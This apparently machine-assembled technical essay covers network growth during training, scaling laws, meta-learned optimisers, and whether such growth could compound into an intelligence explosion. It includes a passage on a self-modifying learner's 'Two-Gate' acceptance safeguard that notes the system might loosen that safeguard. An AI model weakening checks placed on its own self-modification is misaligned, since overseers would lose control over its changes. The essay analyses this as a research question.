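This works only if applying the nonlinear function a second time makes no difference. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that ReLU meets this condition but the older sigmoid function does not. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, and a second application turns 0.5 into 0.62. Mitchell and colleagues avoid the problem with an adjustable function that starts as a straight line and bends during training.

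In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, each layer computes a correction and adds it to its input, so a new layer whose correction is zero leaves the network's function unchanged. But Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, found that adding such layers can slow learning, and that new layers consisting entirely of zeros cannot train. Random or copied layers worked best, even though adding them made the error jump. Yu and colleagues also found that the size of the jump did not predict the final error. Preserving the function protects what the network has already learned when it grows, but it is a poor guide to how well the larger network will learn.

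### Deciding when and where to grow

The oldest triggers for adding capacity use the network's remaining error. In cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published in 1989, candidate neurons train until their outputs correlate as strongly as possible with that error. The best candidate joins the network and the process repeats. NEAT, from 2002, uses evolution instead. *Beyond Neuron Addition* describes it as growing a graph in which every point is a neuron and every link is a weight. Random mutations add points and links, and the networks that perform better leave more offspring.

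Many later methods wait until the error stops falling before they add neurons, which is slow and doesn't show where the new neurons should go. Mitchell and colleagues decide both when and where to add them using one number, the **natural expansion score**. It measures how much of the needed change in the outputs the current parameters can produce.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, a constant that it adds to its output for each of two pictures. To reduce the error, the first output should rise by 3 and the second should fall by 1. The constant can only move both together, so the closest it can get is to raise both by 1. The score is the average of the squared changes it can produce, (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Adding a neuron that is active only for the first picture would let the outputs move independently and make both desired changes, so the score would rise to (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A neuron equally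 active for both pictures would duplicate the constant, and the score would stay at 1.

In general the score is

$$s = g^{\top} F^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters and $F$, the Fisher matrix, records how far the parameters' effects on the outputs overlap. The program generates candidate neurons and layers with random weights and picks the one that raises $s$ the most. It adds this candidate only if the relative increase in $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and the absolute increase exceeds a second threshold $\alpha$. Then it looks for another.

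This process cannot run away. The first addition lifts the score above $\alpha$, each later one multiplies it by more than $1 + \tau$, and it can never pass the ceiling $s_{\max}$ (5 in the example). So the number of additions in one round, $N$, satisfies

$$N < 1 + \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/\alpha)}{\ln(1+\tau)}$$

If each addition must double the score and $\alpha$ is a thousandth of the ceiling, the right-hand side is 10.97, which allows at most ten additions. But the bound applies to a single round, and training between rounds can allow more additions.

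In practice the networks stopped growing anyway. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they started with one hidden layer of ten neurons, soon added a second layer, and ended with 50 to 60 hidden neurons and more than 97% accuracy on pictures held out from training. When Mitchell and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the networks' final size rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures between 10% and 60% of the full set. Above 60%, it did not rise further. They suggest that the remaining pictures were too similar to the earlier ones to require more neurons.

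In *Spotting Expressivity Bottlenecks and Fixing Them Optimally*, Verbockhaven and Charpiat apply a similar idea to each layer. They compare the change in a layer's activity that would reduce the error with the closest change that a small weight update could produce. A large gap means the layer needs more neurons, and they can calculate the best starting weights for those neurons instead of choosing among random candidates.

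### Experiments with small networks

Radhakrishnan, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Neural Networks*, make the number of neurons itself a parameter that gradient descent can adjust. Neurons fade in smoothly as this number rises, and the error includes an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + c\,(N - N_{\text{target}})^2$$

In one test, networks learned a curve from 40 random data points. Some started with five hidden neurons, while others grew toward a target of five. Over 200 trials, the fixed networks' average final error was about five times that of the growing networks. On a harder task, sorting points on interleaved spirals, growing networks were about as accurate as fixed networks with twice as many neurons.

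Networks that grew quickly did no better than fixed ones, and those that grew too slowly were still small when training ended and did worse. Gradient descent adjusts $N$, but the penalty pulls it towards a target that people chose, so it would be a stretch to say that training finds the size a network needs.

In *Growing with Experience*, Fehring, Lindauer and Eimer (2025) tested growth in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Large networks are hard to train this way. Their method, GrowNN, starts with a small network and inserts pass-through layers at evenly spaced points during training. In a room-navigation task in the game environment MiniHack, growth raised the success rate of deep networks from 6% to as much as 54%. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, deep networks of fixed size earned no more than the reward for staying alive, while the grown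 ones learned to walk forward and scored up to 72% higher.

That is a large gain over fixed networks of the same depth. But on the MiniHack task, a fixed single-layer network beat all the grown ones, so growth solved a problem that a smaller network didn't have. *Adaptive Neural Networks Using Residual Fitting* (2023) similarly reports that on Ant, for the part of the agent that predicts future reward, a small network did better than either a large one or one that grew whenever an extra network could reduce its remaining error.

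*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* reports better results than three leading methods on benchmarks with more than 40 control tasks. Its agent grows its network but also gives old experience less and less weight, so the results can't be attributed to growth alone.

### Growing transformers

With language models, the main reason to grow is cost. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text), so every token that a model processes while it is small is cheap. If a model grows from $N_{\text{small}}$ to $N_{\text{large}}$ active parameters after a fraction $f$ of its training, the saving compared with training at full size from the start is

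$$\text{saving} = f\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{large}}}\right)$$

Bu trains a model with one layer, or with none between its input and output stages, for 80% of the training steps, then expands it to full depth all at once. The small model uses almost no compute, so this saves about 80% of the total. For a 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the final error was within 0.2% of the error of a model trained at full depth throughout.

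What the shallow model learned carries over to the grown model, even though the error jumps at the moment of growth as if everything had been lost. Bu tested this by training a full-depth model from scratch for only as many steps as the grown model had after its expansion. The model trained from scratch ended up significantly worse, so the brief training at full depth doesn't fully explain the grown model's performance.

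These savings depend on when the model grows, because it then needs a period of training at a high learning rate to catch up. If the learning rate stays constant until near the end, the model can grow as late as about 80% of the way through training. Language models that grew after the halfway point never caught up under the common cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually from early on. Bu also points out that several earlier studies did not count the training of the small model, which made their speed-ups look larger than they were.

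Width is harder to add, because copied neurons in the same layer can stay identical as training continues. Yu and colleagues trained models on 200 billion tokens and doubled one or both of two widths halfway through. This used 20% to 35% less compute than training at full size from the start. In the largest case, active parameters rose from 450 million to 1.5 billion, and training took 140 hours instead of 209. The final error was 0.2% to 0.9% higher than with full-size training, but the average score on 12 benchmarks was slightly better in all three cases. At equal compute, the grown models had lower error.

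The largest example is *InfiX-V1* (2026), a language model with 209 billion parameters that grew in four steps during training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. The first step increased the number of experts each token uses. The second stacked two partial copies of the model to add layers, the third copied the busiest experts with a little noise, and the fourth increased the number of experts per token again.

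Tests on smaller models measured what a single depth growth is worth. With $C$ as the training compute, including the compute spent before growth, the fitted error was $2.426\,C^{-0.0597}$ for models trained from scratch and $2.394\,C^{-0.0597}$ for grown ones. To reach the same error, a grown model needs

$$\left(\frac{2.394}{2.426}\right)^{1/0.0597} \approx 0.80$$

times as much compute, a saving of 20%. The developers also advertise roughly eight times more "intelligence per compute" than the best competing model, but that figure compares whole training recipes, including data and hardware use, so it isn't a measurement of growth.

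Growing a network may do more than save compute. In a common type of ordinary transformer, the layers in the second half contribute much less to the output than those in the first half. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found that models grown by repeatedly copying their middle layers made better use of their depth. This might explain why some grown models reason better than ordinary ones of the same size.

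### Where growth fails

New neurons are often redundant even when they aren't exact copies. Verbockhaven and Charpiat argue that adding whichever neurons reduce the error fastest tends to duplicate what existing neurons do, especially if the network hasn't finished training at its current size. An existing neuron could have made the same improvement with a few more updates, so the network ends up larger than necessary.

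Growth can also disrupt the optimiser. Adam, from which AdamW derives, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, but a new weight has no past gradients to average. When Yu and colleagues widened a model with exact copies, copying these averages and erasing all of them both led to slow recovery and a higher final error, because either choice gives the two halves the same averages. *UpLoop* (2026) also copies the averages along with the weights, but it does so when adding layers. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' result because copied layers sit at different depths and receive different gradients, so they don't stay identical.

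It is unclear how much of the setback after growth comes from the optimiser. *SoftModel* (2026) tested this by copying the optimiser's averages from the old network into the grown one. The temporary setback didn't change, which suggests that the change in the network's function caused it, at least in that system. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a very small language model and found no single best way to start. Exact copies did best over 16 training steps, and also over 128 steps with added randomness. Without the randomness, leaving the new half dormant at the start did best over 128 steps.

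Finally, a grown network may be no better than one trained normally. *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026) compared the two on four small image classifiers. The average training error was 0.0066 with growth and 0.0072 without, and the grown networks had also benefited from the training of their shallower versions. A grown network can also lose an early lead. Bu cites several studies in which ordinary language models converted into mixture-of-experts models fell behind models trained from scratch after a few hundred billion tokens.

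### What people still decide

| System | When it grows | Where it grows | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | When the score passes thresholds set by people | Where the score rises most | Best of a set of random candidates |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Gradually, towards a target size set by people | In a preset order | Random |
| GrowNN | At evenly spaced points | In a part of the network chosen by people | Pass-through layers |
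| Bu | Once, at a time estimated from two small trial runs | Throughout the depth | Random or copied |
| Yu and colleagues | Once, halfway through | In widths chosen by people | Copies, with separate optimiser treatment |
| *InfiX-V1* | In four steps planned by people | Layers, then the busiest experts | Copies, with noise for the experts |

Mitchell and colleagues' system leaves the least for people to decide, because the network's own gradients determine when and where it grows. But people still defined the score, set both thresholds and specified how to generate the candidates, and the rule for growing stays the same however many times the network grows.

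In all six systems, people also choose the task, the data, the computing budget and the update rule. The update rule for most of *InfiX-V1* changed from AdamW to Muon during training, but its engineers made that change.

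## Whether added capacity alone can compound

A network that grows during training can take less compute to train than one that starts large. For growth to compound, however, each enlargement has to make the system better, and the better system has to bring the next enlargement sooner. Researchers have thoroughly measured how enlargement improves a system, but whether that improvement speeds up the next enlargement depends mostly on factors outside the network.

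### What a larger network gains

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Some of this loss is irreducible, because nothing can predict text perfectly. A **scaling law** describes how the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as the model and its training data grow. The usual form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the irreducible loss. Researchers choose the other constants to fit the results of many training runs.

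Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and there is enough data to ignore the last term. Multiplying the parameters by ten then roughly halves the reducible loss, since $10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5$. Multiplying them by a hundred leaves about a quarter of the original, and by a thousand about an eighth.

Measured exponents are close to this. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of the same runs, gave 0.35 and 0.37. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are really one third. They derive this from general features of transformers, and expect better data or a better design to change $A$ and $B$ but not the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

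The exponent also depends on the form of the law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the usual form to two large sets of training runs and got 0.27 and 0.34 for parameters. But they found that increasing size and data together helps more than the sum of two separate terms allows, so they raised that sum to a power $k$. On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. The fitted $k$ was 0.41 for one set and 0.31 for the other. With unlimited data, the reducible loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha k}$, with exponents of only 0.13 and 0.23.

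Along with these lower figures, the new law has a lower floor $E$. Under the new law, more of the loss is therefore reducible, but that larger amount shrinks more slowly, so the lower figures do not mean that growth helps less than people thought. None of the runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off.

### More parameters need more data

Adding parameters brings these gains only if the training data grows too. With Liu and Gore's exponents, the best way to use a given amount of compute is to increase the data $D$ in proportion to the parameters $N$. Halving the reducible loss then takes eight times the parameters and eight times the data. Training compute is about $6ND$, so it increases 64-fold.

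Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested what happens when the data stays fixed. They trained models of increasing size on the same 200 million tokens, with several passes over the text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models kept improving only after the researchers strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The loss then followed

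$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already down to about 0.04, and that is all that any further growth could gain. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27. That is also a way of adding capacity, but it has a limit too, and in both cases people had to find the right settings.

Kim and colleagues point out that training compute grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. Liu and Gore suspect that the number of training steps matters more than the amount of fresh text, so reusing data might help a great deal. But the penalty for repeating data grows more than proportionally with the ratio of a model's capacity to its unique data, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026).

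The research organisation Forethought looked hard for data shortages that would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and remained sceptical that the ones it found would do so. But the explosions it considers include better algorithms, which might learn more from the same text, and a system that can only add capacity can't improve its algorithms.

### Closing the loop

A deliberately simple model shows what it would take for such gains to feed on themselves. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real system. Let $C$ be capacity and let capability be $C^a$. If capability means the inverse of the reducible loss, then $a$ is the scaling exponent, roughly 0.3. New capacity arrives at a rate of $s$ times capability to the power $b$, so

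$$\frac{dC}{dt} = s\,(C^{a})^{b} = s\,C^{ab}$$

This is the growth equation with capacity in place of capability and an exponent of $ab$. Capacity compounds if $ab$ is at least 1. With $a = 0.3$, $b$ must be at least 3.3.

That condition is demanding. With $a = 0.3$, a system needs ten times the capacity to double its capability. To keep its capacity growing at the same percentage rate, the system must then use that doubled capability to add capacity ten times as fast as before.

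The condition is the same for capability. Writing $A$ for $C^a$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = as\,A^{\,1 + b - 1/a}$$

so the growth exponent is $r = 1 + b - 1/a$. This has the same form as $1 + \lambda - \beta$ in Jones's model of research. Here $b$ plays the part of $\lambda$, and $1/a$ measures how much harder each further improvement gets.

The table starts from $C = 1$ with $s = 1$ and $a = 0.3$.

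| $b$ | $ab$ | Capacity at $t = 10$ | Capability at $t = 10$ | Capability at $t = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 55.9 | 3.3 | 16.2 |
| 10/3 | 1 | 22,026 | 20.1 | About 10 trillion |
| 4 | 1.2 | No value (infinite at $t = 5$) | No value | No value |

The online post *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* argues similarly that scaling laws give strongly diminishing returns, so a rapid takeoff from scaling alone looks unlikely, and that the main uncertainty is how far a lower loss helps a system get more compute. That uncertainty is about $b$. The post goes too far in saying that all returns below the threshold converge on some maximum level of intelligence, because the systems in the table with $b$ below 10/3 never stop improving, although their proportional rate of improvement falls.

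The required value of $b$ depends on how one measures capability. With Videau and colleagues' exponents it would be between 4 and 8. The product $ab$ doesn't have this problem. If someone uses the square of the old measure, $a$ doubles and $b$ halves. So the condition for compounding can do without any scale of capability: **doubling the capacity must at least double the rate at which new capacity arrives.**

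### Where the feedback could come from

For the growing digit classifier, $b$ is zero, and for the networks of Mitchell and colleagues it may even be negative, because a network that already fits its data needs less added capacity.

For $b$ to be positive, greater capability must lead to more hardware. It can do so through revenue, since a better model can earn more money to buy chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two other routes, both through the chip industry. In one loop AI designs better chips, and in the other AI and robots build more of them. Both loops can improve AI even if its software never changes, because extra computing power can train larger models and run more copies of existing ones.

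Davidson and colleagues judge that these loops could be strong. They report that each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect fewer doublings from intellectual work alone, but more than one. They think it about 65% likely that the chip-design loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the work, and about 80% likely for the chip-building loop. These are judgements about industries that AI does not yet run, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

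The extra copies matter because they get around the small value of $a$. Twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of the same model, whatever the scaling law. If those copies produce hardware in proportion to their number, doubling capacity doubles the rate at which new capacity arrives. That makes $ab$ equal to 1, even though no copy is more capable than the first. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about robots, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Duplicated effort and scarce materials would lower the exponent, while improved designs would raise it.

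So capacity can compound without any change to the learning algorithm, as it did in Solomonoff's model. But the "self" that improves is then a whole industry of models, chip designers, factories and customers. The network supplies some of the labour, and everything that turns this labour into more capacity lies outside it. Such an industry also seems unlikely to leave its learning algorithm alone, because a model that can do research on chips can probably do research on training methods too.

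### Growing on fixed hardware

Suppose instead that the system must grow on the hardware it already has. The usual rule of thumb, from Chinchilla, is 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute for a model with $N$ parameters is then $6N \times 20N = 120N^2$, as in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), so doubling the parameters quadruples the training time.

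Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. On the same hardware, training would take a year for a model with twice the parameters, four years for one with four times as many, and 16 years for one with eight times as many. With Liu and Gore's exponents, the 16-year model would have half the reducible loss of the three-month one.

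Growing the model during training reduces the compute required, but only by a roughly constant factor. If growth saved 80% of the compute, as it did in Bu's experiments, the 16 years would become a little over three, but the next doubling would still take four times as long. The generation times still get longer without limit, so by Ord's theorem there can be no singularity.

Forethought asked whether long training runs would stop AI progress from accelerating once AI does all the research, and concluded that they probably wouldn't. In its central estimate, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because developers use one doubling to train an equally good model in half the time. A system that never improves its learning algorithm can't shorten its training runs this way, because it doesn't become more efficient.

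### When growth outruns the evidence

Learning theory also links capacity to data. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner that keeps enlarging itself loses a basic guarantee unless its growth is capped.

The guarantee is **PAC learning**, short for "probably approximately correct". A family of classifiers has this property if a suitable learner, given enough examples, will with probability at least $1 - \delta$ choose a classifier whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family. This must hold for any tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and chance of failure $\delta$, and the number of examples needed can depend on these two values but not on where the examples come from.

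The theorem measures a family's capacity by its **VC dimension**, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The learner from the first section classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. With degree 1, it can give two points any of the four possible labellings, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because a straight line crosses zero only once. So its VC dimension is 2, and for polynomials of degree $d$ it is $d + 1$.

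Now suppose the learner can raise the degree whenever this improves its fit, and it is given 20 points labelled by coin flips. At degree 19 it can fit all 20 labels perfectly, but it will still get about half of all new points wrong. The perfect fit is not evidence of learning, because polynomials of that degree can fit any labels on 20 points. If the learner is given more points, it can raise the degree again. The family of polynomials at each degree has a finite VC dimension, but the union of all the families the learner might reach has an infinite one.

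This union is what the theorem is about. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for all the classifiers that the learner could ever reach under its own rule for modifying itself. Then $\mathcal{G}$ is PAC-learnable if and only if there is some finite $K$ such that

$$\text{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K$$

If such a $K$ exists, the difference between the error rate on $m$ examples and the true error rate is at most of the order of $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/m}$. Doubling the capacity therefore requires about twice as many examples for the same bound. If no such $K$ exists, then for any number of examples the learner will fail on some source of data, however good its optimiser is.

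Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. The learner may adopt a change only if it meets both.

1. The error rate on reserved examples must fall by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the most by which a measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one. It counts twice because both the old and the new measurement may be off, and $\tau$ is the real gain that the learner must achieve.
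2. The new family must lie inside a larger family chosen before anyone looks at the reserved examples. The VC dimension of this larger family may not exceed a cap $K(m)$, which depends on the number of training examples.

For example, if $\varepsilon_V$ is one percentage point and $\tau$ is half a point, the measured error must fall by 2.5 points for a change to be accepted, and the true error will then, with high probability, fall by at least half a point. The improvements must therefore end. If the error rate starts at 10% and the best classifier under the cap has an error rate of 2%, at most 16 changes can be accepted. Only more data can justify a higher cap. As with any acceptance test, something must also keep the system from loosening the safeguard, and Wang and colleagues leave that problem open.

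Their proofs assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent that collects its own data breaks this assumption, because its earlier actions affect what it sees and the data changes as the agent does. The theorem is also about the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do much better than such bounds predict, so a learner without the guarantee may still do well on the data it encounters. For example, with strong enough weight decay, Kim and colleagues' models kept improving, though by less and less, even when they were far too large for their data by the usual rule.

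### Bigger brains

Human evolution is perhaps the most intuitive case for capacity. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the rules its neurons learn by may have changed little since the two lineages split. If so, more of the same machinery took a primate from simple tools to spacecraft. Yudkowsky adds that the gains don't seem to have become much harder. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits this comparison is grossly oversimplified.

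The post *AI self-improvement is possible* argues that human intelligence did not come from simply scaling up brains. If size were enough, several species should have approached human intelligence at similar rates, since dolphins and elephants are fairly intelligent too. This is weak evidence, because those animals have no hands and so benefit less from intelligence. The post also notes that children learn to walk more slowly than other animals despite having similar reaction times, and takes this as a sign that they are building new ways of learning. One reply offers the simpler explanation that human babies are born with unfinished brains because a larger head would endanger the mother.

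Even if the learning rules did stay the same, the argument supports a high value of $a$ and has little bearing on $b$. Natural selection enlarged the brain. Intelligence may have made a larger brain more advantageous, but hominids did not use their intelligence to design larger brains. The growth that did compound came from larger populations and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky instead concludes that because people achieved all this without being able to reinvest any of it in larger brains, a machine that can do so should grow faster. That would follow if the machine's gains produced enough new capacity, but the argument still needs to establish that they would.

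### Self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, seems to be a better example, because each improvement helps it improve further. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how a neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations uses this output to choose a move. The program learns only from games against itself, so whenever it improves, its opponent and its training data improve too. It became far stronger than any human while its learning algorithm stayed the same.

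Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how this kind of improvement depends on capacity. They trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago, another game won by lining up pieces, and expressed strength as odds rather than Elo ratings. In Connect Four, strength grew with network size $N$ as $N^{0.88}$ when training time was not the limit. It grew as compute to the power 0.55 when the network size was the best one for each compute budget. The exponents for Pentago were almost the same. In both games, the curves flattened as the agents approached perfect play.

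Those exponents are much higher than those of language models, but they still describe accumulation. On fixed hardware, compute is proportional to time $t$, so the best achievable strength grows as $t^{0.55}$ and its proportional growth rate, $0.55/t$, keeps falling. The same holds for any other power of time. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from earlier experiments with the game Hex. Strength in those experiments grew faster than linearly, but its proportional growth rate, $1.3/t$, also fell.

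Self-play therefore shows that a fixed algorithm can far exceed human ability without compounding, at least in games whose rules allow unlimited practice and determine exactly who won. Winning at Hex doesn't add hardware either, so $b$ is zero.

### New ways of learning inside the weights

The most serious objection is that the learning may not stay the same. Even if gradient descent is fixed, it can produce a network that is skilled at learning. Language models already pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. *AI self-improvement is possible* gives the human example of someone who starts a new game by treating it as a familiar one and then improves rapidly. A large enough network might acquire many such methods, and the update rule its makers wrote would then be a poor description of how it learns.

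If Liu and Gore are right, none of this will appear as a better scaling exponent, since they expect the exponent to stay the same at any size. But a model can gain a particular ability without any visible change in a smooth curve of average loss, and *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* allows that scaling might push a model past a threshold where stronger forms of self-improvement become possible.

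Capacity can compound in this way only if what the model has learned about learning affects how it grows next. Learning well from a prompt doesn't have this effect by itself, because the same update rule will train the model's larger successor. The model could work on chips or earn money for hardware, which would raise $b$ through the outside channels already described. It could also choose its successor's training data or write a better update rule, but then it would be doing more than adding capacity.

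## Meta-learning and networks that change their own learning rule

A system that improves its own update rule is doing meta-learning rather than adding capacity. Meta-learning looks more promising as a route to compounding improvement, because a better learning algorithm speeds up all later learning. But in nearly every system so far, a second learning algorithm, designed by people, finds the better one.

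### The two loops

The inner loop of a meta-learning system is ordinary training. It starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and applies an update rule $U$ to one batch of data $d$ after another:

$$\theta_{k+1} = U_\phi(\theta_k, d_k)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the learning rule's settings. It might be a single number, such as the step size in gradient descent, or all the weights of a neural network that takes gradients as input and outputs updates.

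The outer loop changes $\phi$ so that inner learning ends with better results:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \gamma \, \frac{\partial}{\partial \phi} \sum_i L_i\big(\theta_K^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\theta_K^{(i)}$ denotes the parameters after $K$ inner steps on task $i$, $L_i$ is their error on that task, and $\gamma$ is the outer loop's step size.

A small example can be done by hand. Two tasks have one parameter each, $w$, which starts at 1 and should end at 0. The errors are $L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $L_2 = w^2$, so the gradients at the start are 1 and 2. The inner loop takes one step of gradient descent with step size $\phi$, which moves $w$ to $1 - \phi$ on the first task and to $1 - 2\phi$ on the second. The total error after learning is

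$$J(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\phi)^2 + (1-2\phi)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\phi} = 9\phi - 5$$

With $\phi = 0.1$ at first and $\gamma = 0.05$, the derivative is −4.1, so the first outer step raises $\phi$ by 0.205.

| Outer steps | $\phi$ | $w$ on task 1 | $w$ on task 2 | Total error $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 1.045 |
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.695 | 0.390 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.582 | 0.165 | 0.197 |
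| Limit | 0.556 | 0.444 | −0.111 | 0.111 |

The limit, 5/9, is a compromise. The best step size would be 1 for the first task alone and 1/2 for the second.

In real systems, one outer step takes far more computation, because it runs the inner loop for hundreds or thousands of steps on many tasks. Derivatives through such long chains of updates are also unreliable. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, therefore estimate the outer derivative by running the inner loop with small random changes to $\phi$ and with the opposite changes. They then move $\phi$ towards whichever did better. They used about 6,000 tasks and 1,024 parallel workers.

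### What the outer loop can learn

The outer loop can learn the starting weights and leave the update rule as ordinary gradient descent. MAML, an influential method that Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent do well on each of many tasks. For example, if a model had one weight, and its best value was 2 for one task and 4 for another equally steep task, MAML would start it at 3.

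A learned optimiser replaces the update rule itself. In one standard design, which Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use as a baseline, a small network receives a few numbers about one parameter, such as its current gradient and running averages of past gradients. The small network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the parameter changes by

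$$\Delta\theta = -\lambda_1 \, d \, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. The same network handles every parameter, so an optimiser that learned on tiny models can also train a very large one. Whether it trains the large one well is another matter.

The outer loop can go further still in reinforcement learning, where the rule must also determine what an agent should predict about its future.

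### Learned optimisers against hand-made ones

*VeLO* (2022) used the most computing power of any attempt so far, about 4,000 chips for a month. It often trained new models better than tuned Adam did. It beat every Adam run it was compared with on German-to-English translation, although its training had included no translation. On a network that predicts the properties of molecules, it did only about as well as the median Adam run.

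Scale was the bigger problem. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that training VeLO took roughly ten times the compute of GPT-3, yet VeLO still failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters. The paper's own optimiser, also called Celo2, took 4.5 GPU-hours to train. Its outer loop used only four tasks, all classifying 8 by 8 pixel images. Even so, it stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its training, where it beat AdamW and was competitive with Muon.

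Part of this success comes from giving the outer loop less to learn. An earlier version also learned how the step size should change during training, and it failed on large tasks. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user. It also applies a procedure from Muon to each learned update for a weight matrix.

Huang and colleagues improved Celo2's training in two ways. The outer loop usually starts every inner run from a random network, so it rarely covers the later stages of training, where learned optimisers tend to fail. The new method saves the network at its lowest error and often resumes from there. It also trains the optimiser to imitate a hand-made one at first, then gradually shifts to reducing the error directly. The resulting optimiser had the lowest error on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, ahead of AdamW and Muon, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. On a standard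 image-recognition test, a vision transformer reached 76.4% accuracy with the learned optimiser and 74.0% with AdamW.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reports a learned optimiser that matches Adam on the language model BERT-Base. It updates about 10,000 times as many parameters there as the largest model in its training had, but Adam still handles the input and output layers.

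Learned optimisers are therefore roughly level with hand-made ones. They are ahead on some small and medium-sized models and behind the best hand-made optimiser on the largest model tested. That is a big advance since 2022, but the comparison makes them look slightly better than they are, because the leading ones include part of Muon, a hand-made optimiser.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

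Hand-made rules for reinforcement learning specify what an agent should predict. DQN, for example, trains the agent to estimate future reward, correcting each estimate using the reward that follows and the estimate for the next situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) showed that an outer loop could find a substitute for such estimates. The loop learned its rule from toy environments alone, and the rule then trained agents to play Atari video games at a non-trivial level.

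DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, does this on a much larger scale. Each agent outputs a policy $\pi$ (a probability for each action) and two sets of predictions, $y$ and $z$, whose meaning nobody specifies. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent's weights then move to reduce

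$$L = D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $D$ measures how far an output is from its target and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers some auxiliary predictions that people did define. The meta-network's weights are the $\phi$ of this system. At first they are random, and so is the learning rule. A population of agents learns under the rule in many environments at once, and the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to raise the rewards they earn.

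The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 games of the Atari benchmark. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any published hand-designed rule. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Finding the rule took 128 agents and 1,024 Google TPU cores running for 64 hours. The best version emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to only three full-length training runs.

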